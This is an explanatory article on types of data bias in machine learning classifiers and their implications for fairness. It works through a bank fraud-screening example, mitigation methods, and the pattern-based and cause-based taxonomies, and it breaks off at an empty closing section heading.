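# Types of data bias in machine learning and what they imply for fairness

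## Classifiers, groups and error rates

Data bias in machine learning is a systematic difference in how a dataset represents groups of people. One group may have fewer records than another, or the staff who label the records may make more mistakes about it. A program that learns from such data can refuse loans, jobs or bank accounts to deserving members of one group more often than to those of another. Research on these disparities, usually called algorithmic fairness, has produced hundreds of corrective methods but has put less effort into working out which method suits which fault in the data. Taxonomies of data bias are meant to help with this. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) proposed one at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*. They argued that tying unfairness to concrete patterns in the data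 allows a better-informed choice of remedy. Assessing that claim requires some terms, which can be explained using their example of a bank that screens online account applications.

### A bank that screens for fraud

Fraudsters open accounts under stolen or invented identities, spend the full credit line and disappear. To stop them, the bank uses a classifier, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into two classes. For each past application, the bank has features X, such as the email address or the income on the form, and a label Y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest application. "Positive" means Y = 1, so the positive class here is fraud. A third variable, the protected attribute Z, records which group a person belongs to, such as an age band or a sex. Z may or may not be among the features.

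The classifier gives each application a score S between 0 and 1, which is higher for applications that look more like past fraud. The bank picks a threshold t and flags every application that scores above it. Lowering t catches more fraud but also turns away more honest people. A false positive is an honest person whom the bank refuses an account, and a false negative is a fraudster who gets one, which costs the bank money.

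Suppose the bank receives 20,000 applications, half from people who give their age as over 50 (group A) and half from younger applicants (group B). Suppose also that it later learns whether each application was fraudulent, which real banks do not. The counts below are made up but close to the real case, where about 1% of applications are fraudulent and the bank tolerates a false positive rate of at most 5%.

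| Outcome at a single threshold | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, flagged (true positives) | 140 | 50 |
| Fraud, missed (false negatives) | 60 | 50 |
| Honest, flagged (false positives) | 686 | 297 |
| Honest, accepted (true negatives) | 9,114 | 9,603 |
| All applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Everything else follows by division.

| Measure | What it divides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
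| Prevalence | frauds by all applications | 200 / 10,000 = 2% | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| False positive rate | flagged honest people by all honest people | 686 / 9,800 = 7% | 297 / 9,900 = 3% |
| False negative rate | missed frauds by all frauds | 60 / 200 = 30% | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| Precision | flagged frauds by everyone flagged | 140 / 826 = 17% | 50 / 347 = 14% |

The false positive rate across both groups is 983 in 19,700, just under the 5% ceiling. But the bank turns away 7% of honest older applicants and only 3% of honest younger ones. Precision is low in both groups (about five in six people flagged in group A are honest), which is normal when fraud is rare.

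Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here. This classifier gets 94.5% of decisions right, but a bank that flagged nobody would get 98.5% right. Pombal and colleagues therefore hold the overall false positive rate at 5% and compare models by their true positive rate. This is the share of fraud a model catches, which equals 100% minus the false negative rate.

### Which errors count

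In the table, the classifier wrongly flags honest applicants at a higher rate in group A and misses fraud at a higher rate in group B. Whether it is unfair, and to whom, depends on which errors one cares about, and three criteria give three different answers. Ŷ = 1 means that the bank flags the application.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) must equal P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B). The bank does not meet this criterion because it flags 8.3% of group A and 3.5% of group B. Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Z) must be the same for both groups. The bank's rates are 7% for group A and 3% for group B, so it does not meet this criterion either. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z) must be the same for both groups. The bank also fails this criterion, with rates of 70% for group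 A and 50% for group B.

Demographic parity is the easiest criterion to check because it needs no labels, but it is also the hardest to defend. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) give two objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, the criterion rules out a perfect classifier whenever prevalence differs between groups. In the example, a perfect fraud detector would flag 2% of group A and 1% of group B, violating demographic parity.

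The names "equal opportunity" and "predictive equality" can mislead, because which criterion protects deserving people depends on what Y = 1 stands for. Hardt and colleagues had loans in mind, where Y = 1 stands for a borrower who repays, so their equal opportunity protects people who deserve the good outcome. In fraud screening, Y = 1 stands for fraud. Equal opportunity then means catching the same share of fraud in each group, and predictive equality protects deserving applicants.

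Which error rate matters most depends on what a positive decision does to the person who receives it. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a toolkit for auditing classifiers, makes this the key question in a decision tree designed with policymakers. A punitive decision harms people who are wrongly selected, so the audit should compare false positives, while false negatives matter more for assistive decisions, where the harm falls on people wrongly passed over. Refusing an account is punitive for the applicant, which is why Pombal and colleagues judge fairness mainly by predictive equality. Outreach to HIV patients at risk of dropping out of care is assistive, so equal opportunity is the natural choice there.

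False negative rates can be of little use when a program has few places. One of the audits by Saleiro and colleagues covered a US city that wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend, out of about 400,000. With so few places, almost any model misses nearly all future reoffenders in every group. The auditors instead calculated the share of people left off the list who did reoffend, which was 6% among those aged 18 to 25 and 3% among those aged 36 to 55.

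Exact equality is rare, so auditors usually set a tolerance. A common one, borrowed from US employment guidelines, is that the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher. The ratio of the bank's false positive rates is 3 / 7, or 43%.

### Where to intervene

Researchers group the remedies by when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the learning procedure, and post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and found that 123 used pre-processing, 212 used in-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one.

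The simplest change to the data, called unawareness, is to delete Z and train on the rest. This often fails because other features act as proxies from which Z can be guessed. The length of a credit history, for example, reveals a good deal about age. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees with and without the protected attribute and measured the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions. On Dutch census data, deleting the attribute cut the gap from 34.91 to 17.92 percentage points. On US census data, it left the gap almost unchanged, at 16.65 points compared with 16.48.

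Reweighing keeps every record and changes how much each one counts. A record with group z and label y gets the weight

w(z, y) = P(Z = z) × P(Y = y) / P(Z = z, Y = y)

The numerator is how often that combination would occur if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how often it does occur. The bank has 300 frauds and two groups of equal size, so one would expect 150 frauds in each. Group A has 200, so each gets a weight of 150 / 200 = 0.75. Group B has 100, so each gets a weight of 1.5. The weights of honest applications stay close to 1. During training, a missed fraud in group B is penalized twice as heavily as one in group A, and in the weighted data both groups have a prevalence of 1.5%. For learning algorithms that do not accept weights, duplicating some records and dropping others has much the same effect.

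Massaging reaches the same balance by changing labels. Kamiran and Calders first compute how many pairs of labels to swap by multiplying the gap in prevalence by the two group sizes and dividing by the size of the dataset. For the bank, that is 0.01 × 10,000 × 10,000 / 20,000 = 50 pairs. A preliminary model then ranks the records by how likely they are to be fraud, so that the swaps fall on borderline cases. The 50 frauds in group A that rank lowest are relabeled "honest", and the 50 honest applications in group B that rank highest are relabeled "fraud".

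Whether this is sensible depends on what caused the gap. If past investigators were too quick to suspect older applicants, some of the swaps may restore the truth. If older identities really do attract twice as much fraud, the bank has added 100 false labels to its records. When prevalence is already equal, neither swapping nor reweighing changes anything, however large the gap in error rates, because the number of swaps is 0 and every weight is 1.

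In-processing usually means adding a fairness constraint to training. The learner no longer looks for the lowest error overall, but for the lowest error among classifiers whose gap stays within some bound. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) shows how to do this with ordinary learning algorithms. Each training example i gets two costs, Cᵢ⁰ for predicting 0 and Cᵢ¹ for predicting 1, and the algorithm picks the classifier h that minimises the total:

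Σ h(Xᵢ) Cᵢ¹ + (1 − h(Xᵢ)) Cᵢ⁰

This is the same as training on weighted examples, and it happens in rounds. If the classifier from one round flags too many honest people in group A, the procedure raises the penalty for flagging them and trains a new classifier. The result is a random mixture of classifiers with the lowest training error that the constraint allows. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of infosheets on mitigation methods, the underlying algorithm needs no information about Z or the constraint. It only has to fit data and make predictions.

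General methods have drawbacks in a setting like the bank's. *FairGBM* (2022) builds the constraint directly into gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and compares the result with other approaches on account-opening fraud. The comparison excludes the random mixture because its threshold is fixed at 0.5 and the bank needs to set its own. A simpler variant of the reductions method, which searches over a grid of cost settings, came close to perfect parity but caught only 36% as much fraud as *FairGBM*.

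Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. It requires only the scores, each applicant's group and a set of past outcomes. To reach predictive equality, the bank would raise the threshold for group A until it flags 490 of the 9,800 honest applicants, and lower the threshold for group B until it flags 495 of the 9,900. Both false positive rates would then be 5%, and the bank would catch less fraud in group A than before and more in group B.

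In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied the decision to detain defendants before trial. They proved that, if the risk scores are accurate probabilities, setting a threshold for each group gives the greatest net benefit of any rule that satisfies predictive equality. The same is true for demographic parity. Any rule that does not use thresholds detains some lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people from the same group. Swapping these people lowers the false positive rate, because more of the lower-risk people were harmless. A few more high-risk people can then be detained without exceeding the original rate.

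Without a fairness constraint, however, the best rule is a single threshold for everyone, so adding a constraint makes the rule less effective. In data from Broward County, Florida, a single threshold that detained 30% of defendants detained 32% of the black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white defendants who did not. Equalising those rates would have increased violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. For a lender using US credit scores, Hardt and colleagues found that one threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity and 69.8% under demographic parity.

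Equalising rates across groups can harm the people being classified as well as the decision maker. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes screening, which is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. Screening the riskiest 85% of every racial group equalises the screening rates, but it leaves out some people who would benefit and includes others who would not. Group thresholds also require the bank to use Z when it decides on a live application. Kamiran and Calders object to this because it is odd to use the protected attribute to make decisions independent of it, and an organisation may have to defend doing so in court. Reweighing and massaging use Z only in training.

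### One gap, several possible causes

None of these methods starts with finding out why the bank's false positive rates are 7% and 3%. Fraud may be more common among applications in group A. Honest older applicants may resemble fraudsters more closely in the features the bank collects. Or the labels may be wrong because investigators marked honest older people as fraudsters. False positive rates can also differ when fraud is equally common in both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk and applied one threshold to both, and the population with more people at the high-risk end had the higher false positive rate.

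Error rates alone are not enough to distinguish between such causal explanations. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the best score combines a person's financial record with a proxy for group membership, such as the language spoken at home, and using it looks like profiling. In the other, the best score is simply wealth, which differs between the groups and alone determines who repays. Outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so every error rate is identical. Examining the features as well helps little without assumptions about what causes what.

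The right remedy depends on what is wrong with the data. Separate thresholds will equalise the measured error rates in any of these cases, but if the labels are wrong, the measured rates are wrong too, and the true rates may still differ. Reweighing corrects a difference in prevalence but not a difference in features. To choose between these remedies, the bank has to identify the problem in its data, and for that it needs a list of the possible problems.

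## Defining data bias by its statistical pattern

Pombal and colleagues define each kind of data bias as an inequality between two probability distributions, regardless of how the difference arose. Past discrimination, the habits of fraudsters and a badly designed form could all produce the same inequality, and would then count as the same bias. Defining bias this way lets a bank check for most of the inequalities in its own records without a theory of what caused them.

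### The conditions and extensions

The broadest definition is the base condition:

P[X, Y] ≠ P[X, Y | Z]

The left side is how often each combination of features and label occurs among all applicants, and the right side is how often it occurs within one group. When the two differ, knowing an applicant's age group tells us something about the features, the label or both. The sign ≠ means that the difference is statistically significant, or too large to attribute to chance.

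Prevalence disparity is a difference in how common the outcome is:

P[Y] ≠ P[Y | Z]

The example bank has such a disparity, with 2% in group A and 1% in group B. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) describe a similar one in real data in *Turning the Tables*. Among applications to a large bank, the fraud rate was about 2% for people who gave their age as over 50 and 1% for the rest. They suggest that fraudsters pretend to be older because banks give older customers more credit. If so, many of the fraudulent "older applicants" are not older people, and the higher rate is not evidence that older people are less honest.

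Class-conditional bias, or group-wise class-conditional distribution bias in full, is a difference in features among people with the same label:

P[X | Y] ≠ P[X | Y, Z]

This condition compares fraudulent applicants across groups, and honest applicants across groups, so it can hold even when fraud is equally common in every group. For example, a feature might measure how likely an email address is to be fake. Fraudsters who impersonate older people tend to use fake addresses, so the feature identifies fraud better among applicants who say they are older.

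For example, suppose each group has 100 frauds in 10,000 applications. The address looks fake in 80 of group A's frauds, in 30 of group B's, and in 5% of honest applications in both groups. A bank that flagged every fake-looking address would catch 80% of the fraud in group A and 30% in group B. The pooled rate would be 55%, which is wrong for both groups.

The noisy labels condition compares the records with the truth:

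P*[Y | X, Z] ≠ P[Y | X, Z]

P* is the observed distribution and P the true one. In fraud detection, such errors usually come from selective labels, meaning that the bank learns the true outcome only for applications it accepts. Suppose it counts every flagged applicant as a fraudster. At the example classifier's error rates, this adds 686 honest people to group A's frauds and 297 to group B's, which raises the recorded prevalence to 8.9% in group A and 4.0% in group B. The authors also give the medical example that women and people on lower incomes receive less accurate cancer diagnoses, but the study they cite is about predicting reoffending.

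Pombal and colleagues add two "extensions", which can affect fairness without implying the base condition. Group size disparity holds when some groups supply more of the data than others:

P[Z = z] ≠ 1/N

Here N is the number of groups. At the bank that Jesus and colleagues describe, about 80% of applications came from the younger group.

The other extension, train-test disparity, concerns change:

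BC_train ≠ BC_test

BC, the set of bias conditions that hold in a dataset, can change after a model is deployed. For example, a bank might train a model on six months of data in which fake addresses reveal fraud among older applicants. Fraudsters then switch to more convincing addresses, and the class-conditional bias disappears while the model is in use. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) call this dynamic bias in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* and compare the training data with the data after deployment.

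### How the conditions fit together

According to Pombal and colleagues, prevalence disparity, class-conditional bias and noisy labels each imply the base condition. They do not discuss the reverse, but the rules of probability settle it. Any joint probability splits into two factors:

P[X, Y] = P[Y] × P[X | Y]

P[X, Y | Z] = P[Y | Z] × P[X | Y, Z]

If prevalence and the class-conditional distributions are both the same across groups, their products are also the same, and the base condition does not hold.

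Now suppose instead that the products match. Adding them up over all values of X leaves P[Y] = P[Y | Z], so there is no prevalence disparity. Dividing each product by the prevalence leaves P[X | Y] = P[X | Y, Z], so there is no class-conditional bias either. The base condition therefore holds exactly when there is prevalence disparity, class-conditional bias or both. (This is exact for the underlying distributions. In a finite sample, a test on the joint distribution can come out significant when tests on the two factors do not.)

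For the bank, two checks therefore cover every way in which its recorded features and labels can depend on age. If neither finds a dependence, the base condition does not hold, and each combination of features and labels is equally common in every group. A classifier that sees only X must then have the same false positive rate, true positive rate and share of people flagged in every group. Such a classifier can violate these criteria only if there is prevalence disparity or class-conditional bias.

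That guarantee assumes that the labels are true, that future applicants resemble past ones, and that each group is large enough for chance differences to be small. Noisy labels, dynamic bias and group size disparity threaten those assumptions. So although the taxonomy lists noisy labels next to prevalence disparity and class-conditional bias, noisy labels have more in common with the extensions.

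### Wrong labels and the base condition

Noisy labels do not imply the base condition. For example, two groups of 10,000 applicants might each have 100 fraudsters and the same distribution of features. If investigators mislabel a random 1% of the honest applicants as fraudsters, each group gains 99 false labels, for a total of 199 recorded frauds. The noisy labels condition holds because the observed labels differ from the true ones, but the base condition does not, because the groups still have the same feature distribution and recorded fraud rate.

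The formula has Z on both sides, but it doesn't compare groups. The authors seem to have had label bias in mind, where the errors depend on the group, and all their examples are of this kind. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) builds this dependence into its definition, measuring label bias as the share of positive cases in the disadvantaged group that are labelled negative in the data. In the paper's datasets, a positive label is a good outcome, such as being a good credit risk. Errors that affect all groups equally would not fit the paper's definition.

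Label bias can make a dataset look less biased. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 applications, with 200 frauds in A and 100 in B, and investigators overlook 100 of group A's frauds. Recorded prevalence is then 1% in both groups. The only remaining sign of the bias is the 100 frauds among group A's 9,900 applications labeled honest, and these may change the features of that class too little for a test to detect. Pombal and colleagues deliberately create this situation in one experiment.

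This makes noisy labels the hardest condition to use in practice. A bank can estimate prevalence and class-conditional distributions from its records, but it cannot calculate P without knowing the true outcomes. It needs outside information, such as a second investigation of a random sample.

### Definitions that catch too much or too little

Class-conditional bias is broader than the email example, which is about separability, or how well the features distinguish fraud from honest applications within a group. Features unrelated to fraud can also satisfy the formula. Honest older people have longer credit histories than honest younger people, and that difference is enough even if credit history doesn't help detect fraud in either group. Since most real datasets contain some proxy for age, a bank that tests for class-conditional bias will nearly always find it.

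Ceccon and colleagues treat proxies as a separate kind of data bias and measure them by how well a classifier can predict Z from the other features. The taxonomy of Pombal and colleagues does not list proxies separately, but any proxy satisfies the base condition.

Jesus and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original taxonomy, later replaced class-conditional bias with "separability disparity". The new name is clearer, but the formula is worse because P[X, Y] ≠ P[X, Y | Z] is the same as the base condition, so any prevalence disparity satisfies it. One of their datasets has fraud rates of 0.9% and 1.8% in the two age groups. It therefore has a separability disparity by this formula, but their summary of the datasets does not list one.

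Their example is ambiguous in the same way. People aged 20 to 40 use badly lit cash machines more often, so criminals clone their cards more often, and the lighting helps detect fraud in that group. But more cloning also means a higher prevalence of fraud in the group. A definition that matched the name would compare how well a model can separate the classes within each group, for instance by the share of fraud it catches at a 5% false positive rate.

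The definition of dynamic bias has the opposite problem, because it compares sets of conditions and ignores how strong each condition is. Suppose fraud is twice as common in group A as in group B during training and four times as common after deployment. Prevalence disparity holds both times, so the two sets are the same and there is no dynamic bias under this definition. The same is true if the groups swap places, even though the model has then learned to associate fraud with the wrong group. The paper's tests avoid this problem by switching a condition fully on or off.

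In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) restate the idea as a change in the whole distribution, P*(X, Y, Z) ≠ P(X, Y, Z). This definition covers both the doubling and the swap, but it also covers changes that have little to do with groups, such as a rise in fraud that affects everyone equally. Comparing the size of each disparity before and after deployment would be more useful.

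The 1/N benchmark for group size is odd. If 20% of a bank's customers are over 50, a dataset with the same proportion has a group size disparity, while one that draws half its records from customers over 50 has none. The benchmark may be suitable for measuring how much data a model has on each group, but it does not show whether anyone is missing. Ceccon and colleagues measure underrepresentation by the share of the disadvantaged group's records in the original dataset that they remove from training, so a group can be small without being underrepresented.

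A further weakness of the whole taxonomy is that statistical significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. The paper's fraud dataset has more than 500,000 applications. If these split evenly into two groups, fraud rates of 1.00% and 1.06% would differ significantly at the usual 5% level. In a dataset of 20,000 split the same way, rates of 1.00% and 1.25% would not. A large bank could therefore diagnose bias from a trivial gap while a small bank missed one four times the size. The paper requires features and labels to be "sufficiently" dependent on Z but does not specify how much is sufficient.

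### Three versions in one year

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* appeared about two weeks before the longer paper that contains the full taxonomy. The types of bias changed between the two papers, and changed again in *Turning the Tables*.

| Pattern | *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* | *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* | *Turning the Tables* |
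|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence disparity | Absent | Condition | Included |
| Class-conditional bias | Condition | Condition | Replaced by "separability disparity" |
| Noisy labels | Condition | Condition | Absent |
| Group size disparity | Absent | Extension | Included |
| Change over time | "Dynamic bias", a condition | "Train-test disparity", an extension | No formula, but present in two datasets |

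The list of specific bias types in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* is incomplete because it omits prevalence disparity. Suppose fraud is twice as common in group A, but fraudulent applications look the same in both groups, and so do honest ones. The base condition then holds, but none of the specific types does. The paper also lists dynamic bias among the types that imply the base condition. The longer version correctly treats dynamic bias as an extension, since a disparity can be absent from the training data and emerge only after deployment.

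The shorter paper shows how the types combine. It models how fraudsters adapt to a detection system as a combination of class-conditional and dynamic bias, and it treats selective labels as noisy labels that build up over time. Both are cases of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcomes or data it is meant to predict.

### Later use

The taxonomy has spread mainly through the data released with *Turning the Tables*. Jesus and colleagues generated this data, the Bank Account Fraud suite, from a real bank's records as six synthetic datasets of a million applications each. The base dataset keeps roughly the original pattern, and each of the five variants has its own mix of biases. In one variant, the smaller group makes up 10% of the data but fraud is equally common in both groups. Another has groups of equal size with fraud rates of 0.4% and 1.9%, and a third adds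 two features that make fraud easier to detect in one group. The remaining two change over time. In one of them, the fraud rates are 0.3% and 1.7% for six months and then 1.5% in both groups. No variant has noisy labels, because the suite draws only on applications whose true outcome the bank knew.

Some later studies use these datasets without relying on the definitions behind them. *Fair for a few* (2025) splits the base dataset at age 50. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) forms four groups by crossing the same age split with the fraud label. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of fraud detection with a type of neural network, does describe the variants by how they differ in group size, prevalence and separability.

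Schweighofer and colleagues applied the definitions outside banking, to chest X-rays and photographs of faces. They found prevalence disparity in two of their three datasets. The third, FairFace, has none because its creators selected the images to avoid it.

But their restatement introduces new errors. It swaps two factors in the formula for the joint distribution, and it redefines noisy labels as P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X, Z). A bank could check this inequality without knowing the true outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the labels are correct. If fraud really is more common among older applicants than among younger ones with the same features, the inequality holds even when every label is right.

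Schweighofer and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each group because combining several networks makes the predicted probabilities more accurate, which helps in setting thresholds. The type of bias did not guide this choice either. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, mentions the taxonomy in one sentence. Its own account of how predictions change data uses a classification of feedback loops instead.

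### A difference is not yet unfairness

All these conditions describe data, and *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* states that bias in this sense creates only a potential for unfairness in a model trained on that data. For example, if fraud is twice as common in group A as in the other group, the base condition holds, but a perfect fraud detector makes no errors in either group and so satisfies both predictive equality and equal opportunity.

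Ceccon and colleagues avoid this gap by using a definition from an international standard, which counts a property of the data as bias if leaving it unaddressed leads to systems that perform better or worse for different groups. The drawback is that one can't call data biased without knowing what a model will do with them. The inequalities of Pombal and colleagues are weaker evidence of a problem, but a bank can test most of them before it trains a model.

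Even a difference that produces unequal error rates may have an innocent explanation. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) similarly divides disparities in medical images into prevalence, presentation and annotation. Presentation differs, for example, if doctors diagnose one group later, so that the same disease looks more severe on that group's X-rays. Annotation differs if hospitals label the groups by different standards. A higher prevalence among men could reflect physiology, unequal access to healthcare or both, and the data would look the same in each case. The paper therefore leaves it to a medical expert to examine the cause of each disparity.

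## Classifying data bias by its cause

Many researchers classify data bias by how it arose instead of by the pattern it leaves. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates why causes matter with two invented cases. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which then works better for women. In the second, a colleague finds that his model for screening job applicants rarely recommends women. He adds records of women too, but the model does not improve. More data helped the heart attack model because it had lacked examples. The hiring model had learned from ratings that people gave to past candidates, and the new records came with the same kind of ratings.

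### Seven sources along the life of a model

Suresh and Guttag describe seven points at which harm can enter, from the state of the world to the use of the finished model.

Historical bias arises when accurate data describe an unequal world. For example, word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from large collections of text, associate "nurse" with words for women and "engineer" with words for men. Embeddings trained on text from one decade reflect that decade's stereotypes.

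Representation bias means that the data include too few people from some group for the model to work well on that group. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it are worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even a sample that matches the population exactly can have this problem. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, the model has little data on pregnancy to learn from.

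Measurement bias arises when a recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for what it is supposed to measure. Tools that predict crime often use arrests as a stand-in for crimes committed. Because police patrol minority communities more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests there.

Three more sources of bias arise in building and testing the model. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for several groups when the same feature means different things in each. In tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, for example, some phrases that look aggressive are lyrics by a local rapper, and a model trained on all of Twitter would miss this. Learning bias comes from training choices that widen existing gaps. When engineers compress a model to save memory, for instance, it retains what it learned about common features and loses accuracy on rare ones. Evaluation bias comes from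 testing on people who don't represent those the model will be used on. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so developers could get good scores with systems that failed on these women.

Finally, deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose. For example, courts have used tools designed to predict reoffending to help them decide the length of sentences.

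### What a list of causes adds

Suresh and Guttag also write this sequence as a chain of functions. A sampling function s selects people from the population, and measurement functions r and t turn their real characteristics and outcomes into recorded features and labels. Training then produces a model f, a function k evaluates it, and a function h describes how people act on the model's output.

Collecting more records changes only s in the chain. In the two invented cases, the heart attack model's problem was in s, but the hiring model's was in t, so the hiring model needed better ratings. Historical bias can occur even when sampling and measurement are both faultless. Suresh and Guttag suggest that a deliberately unrepresentative sample may help there. They do not offer a checklist of remedies, because that would imply that a complete set of solutions exists.

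The inequalities of Pombal and colleagues cannot provide this kind of guidance because they don't describe how a difference arose. Comparing distributions within the training data also cannot reveal evaluation or deployment bias, because neither appears in those data.

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) gives a longer list of types and places them on a loop that connects data, algorithm and user. Data can bias an algorithm, the algorithm's output can bias its users, and users' behavior then becomes new data. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) adds bias that passes directly from data to users and bias that passes between users, as when a researcher presents slanted results to others. In 2022, the US standards institute NIST sorted its own long list into systemic, human, and statistical or computational bias.

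These lists are hard to test on a dataset because they describe events before or after someone compiled it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reduces the types involved in generating data to four main ones: historical, measurement, representation and omitted variable bias. It distinguishes biases that change the phenomenon itself from biases that change only the dataset. If employers underpay women, for example, accurate records will show lower incomes for women, but so will a survey that misses high-earning women. According to the same work, different types can have very similar effects on the data, and how an analyst interprets them depends on prior assumptions.

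The types also overlap. Suresh and Guttag say that their categories are not mutually exclusive, and Mehrabi and colleagues describe theirs as intertwined, because each turn of the feedback loop affects the next. An auditor can use such a list to decide what to ask the people who collected the data, but needs their answers to tell which types are present.

### A causal scheme for medical images

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, link causes to statistical conditions. They consider models that diagnose a disease from a scan. Let D be the patient's true condition, which nobody observes directly, and let Y be the diagnosis in the records. The scan contains features X_D that the disease produces, such as a lesion, and features X_Z that reveal the patient's group, such as skin colour. A dataset is unbiased if X_Z provides no further information about the diagnosis once X_D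 is known:

P(Y | X_D, X_Z) = P(Y | X_D)

This condition fails if the group causally affects the disease, its appearance or its diagnosis. Each of these effects can be legitimate or unfair.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | Legitimate example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is: P(D \| Z) | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some racial groups have less access to skin clinics, which distorts how common the disease appears |
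| Presentation | How the disease looks: P(X_D \| D, Z) | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of tissue density | Doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage |
| Annotation | How the disease is labelled: P(Y \| D, Z) | Doctors consider age when distinguishing osteoporosis from similar diseases | Software that labels X-rays from written reports is less accurate in Spanish than in English |

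If every diagnosis is correct, Y equals D. Prevalence then matches the prevalence disparity of Pombal and colleagues, and presentation is a form of their class-conditional bias. Annotation corresponds to label bias. The presentation condition is narrower than class-conditional bias because it excludes proxies that only reveal the group, such as the length of a credit history. It is also harder to check, since D is hidden and scans are not already separated into X_D and X_Z.

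Jones and colleagues consider what a model would learn if it fitted its training data perfectly, and they treat errors from imperfect training as a separate problem. Their scheme therefore leaves out group size.

When a difference is legitimate, they recommend ordinary training, sometimes with Z included among the model's inputs. Leaving age out of a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, for example, would remove a real risk factor. For an unfair prevalence disparity, they suggest collecting more data, rebalancing the groups or removing group information from what the model learns. They know of no general remedy for an unfair presentation disparity except better data. Unfair annotation may require relabelling all the data by one standard.

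Later experiments did not support part of this advice. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, by several of the same researchers, tested a method that removes group information. They had suggested this method for prevalence disparities, but it gave little benefit there and worked best under presentation disparities. The researchers had created the biases themselves, so they knew the cause in every case.

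### One set of X-rays, three explanations

Suppose a hospital has chest X-rays of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and a certain shadow appears on 1,000 X-rays from each sex. Doctors diagnosed a disease in 800 of the men with the shadow, 400 of the women with the shadow, and nobody else. A model that can tell men's X-rays from women's will learn to give men with the shadow an 80% chance of disease and women with the shadow a 40% chance. Whether 40% is right depends on why doctors diagnosed fewer women, which can't be determined from the dataset alone.

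| What happened | True chance for a woman with the shadow | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnoses are right, and the shadow is more often harmless in women | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | None |
| Doctors missed half of the women's cases | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | Correct the labels |
| The diagnoses are right, but another 400 sick women with the shadow never had an X-ray | 800 / 1,400 = 57% if everyone had access | Find the missing patients, or count each recorded case twice |

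In the first row, prevalence and presentation both differ between the sexes. The second row is a pure annotation disparity, because the disease is equally common and looks the same in men and women. The third adds unequal access to care. The hospital's records contain the same numbers in all three cases, so no test on those records can distinguish them. If the diagnoses were right, correcting the labels would double the women's scores and lead to unnecessary treatment, but if doctors had missed half the cases, leaving the labels alone would train the model to miss them too.

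Jones and colleagues call this problem "no fair lunch", after the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no single algorithm is best for every problem. They define a fair model as one that would perform perfectly in a world without the unfair causal paths. But for any dataset, one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well and imply different versions of that world, so a remedy that is right under one account is wrong under another.

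The choice of fairness criterion also depends on the cause of the bias. Checking equal opportunity against the hospital's diagnoses assumes that the diagnoses are right. Demographic parity is suitable when the difference between the groups results from the bias.

Data can still rule out some explanations. If doctors had diagnosed 600 of the 1,000 women who had the shadow, they could not have missed half the cases in that group, because that would require 1,200 sick women in a group of 1,000.

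### What experts and extra data can settle

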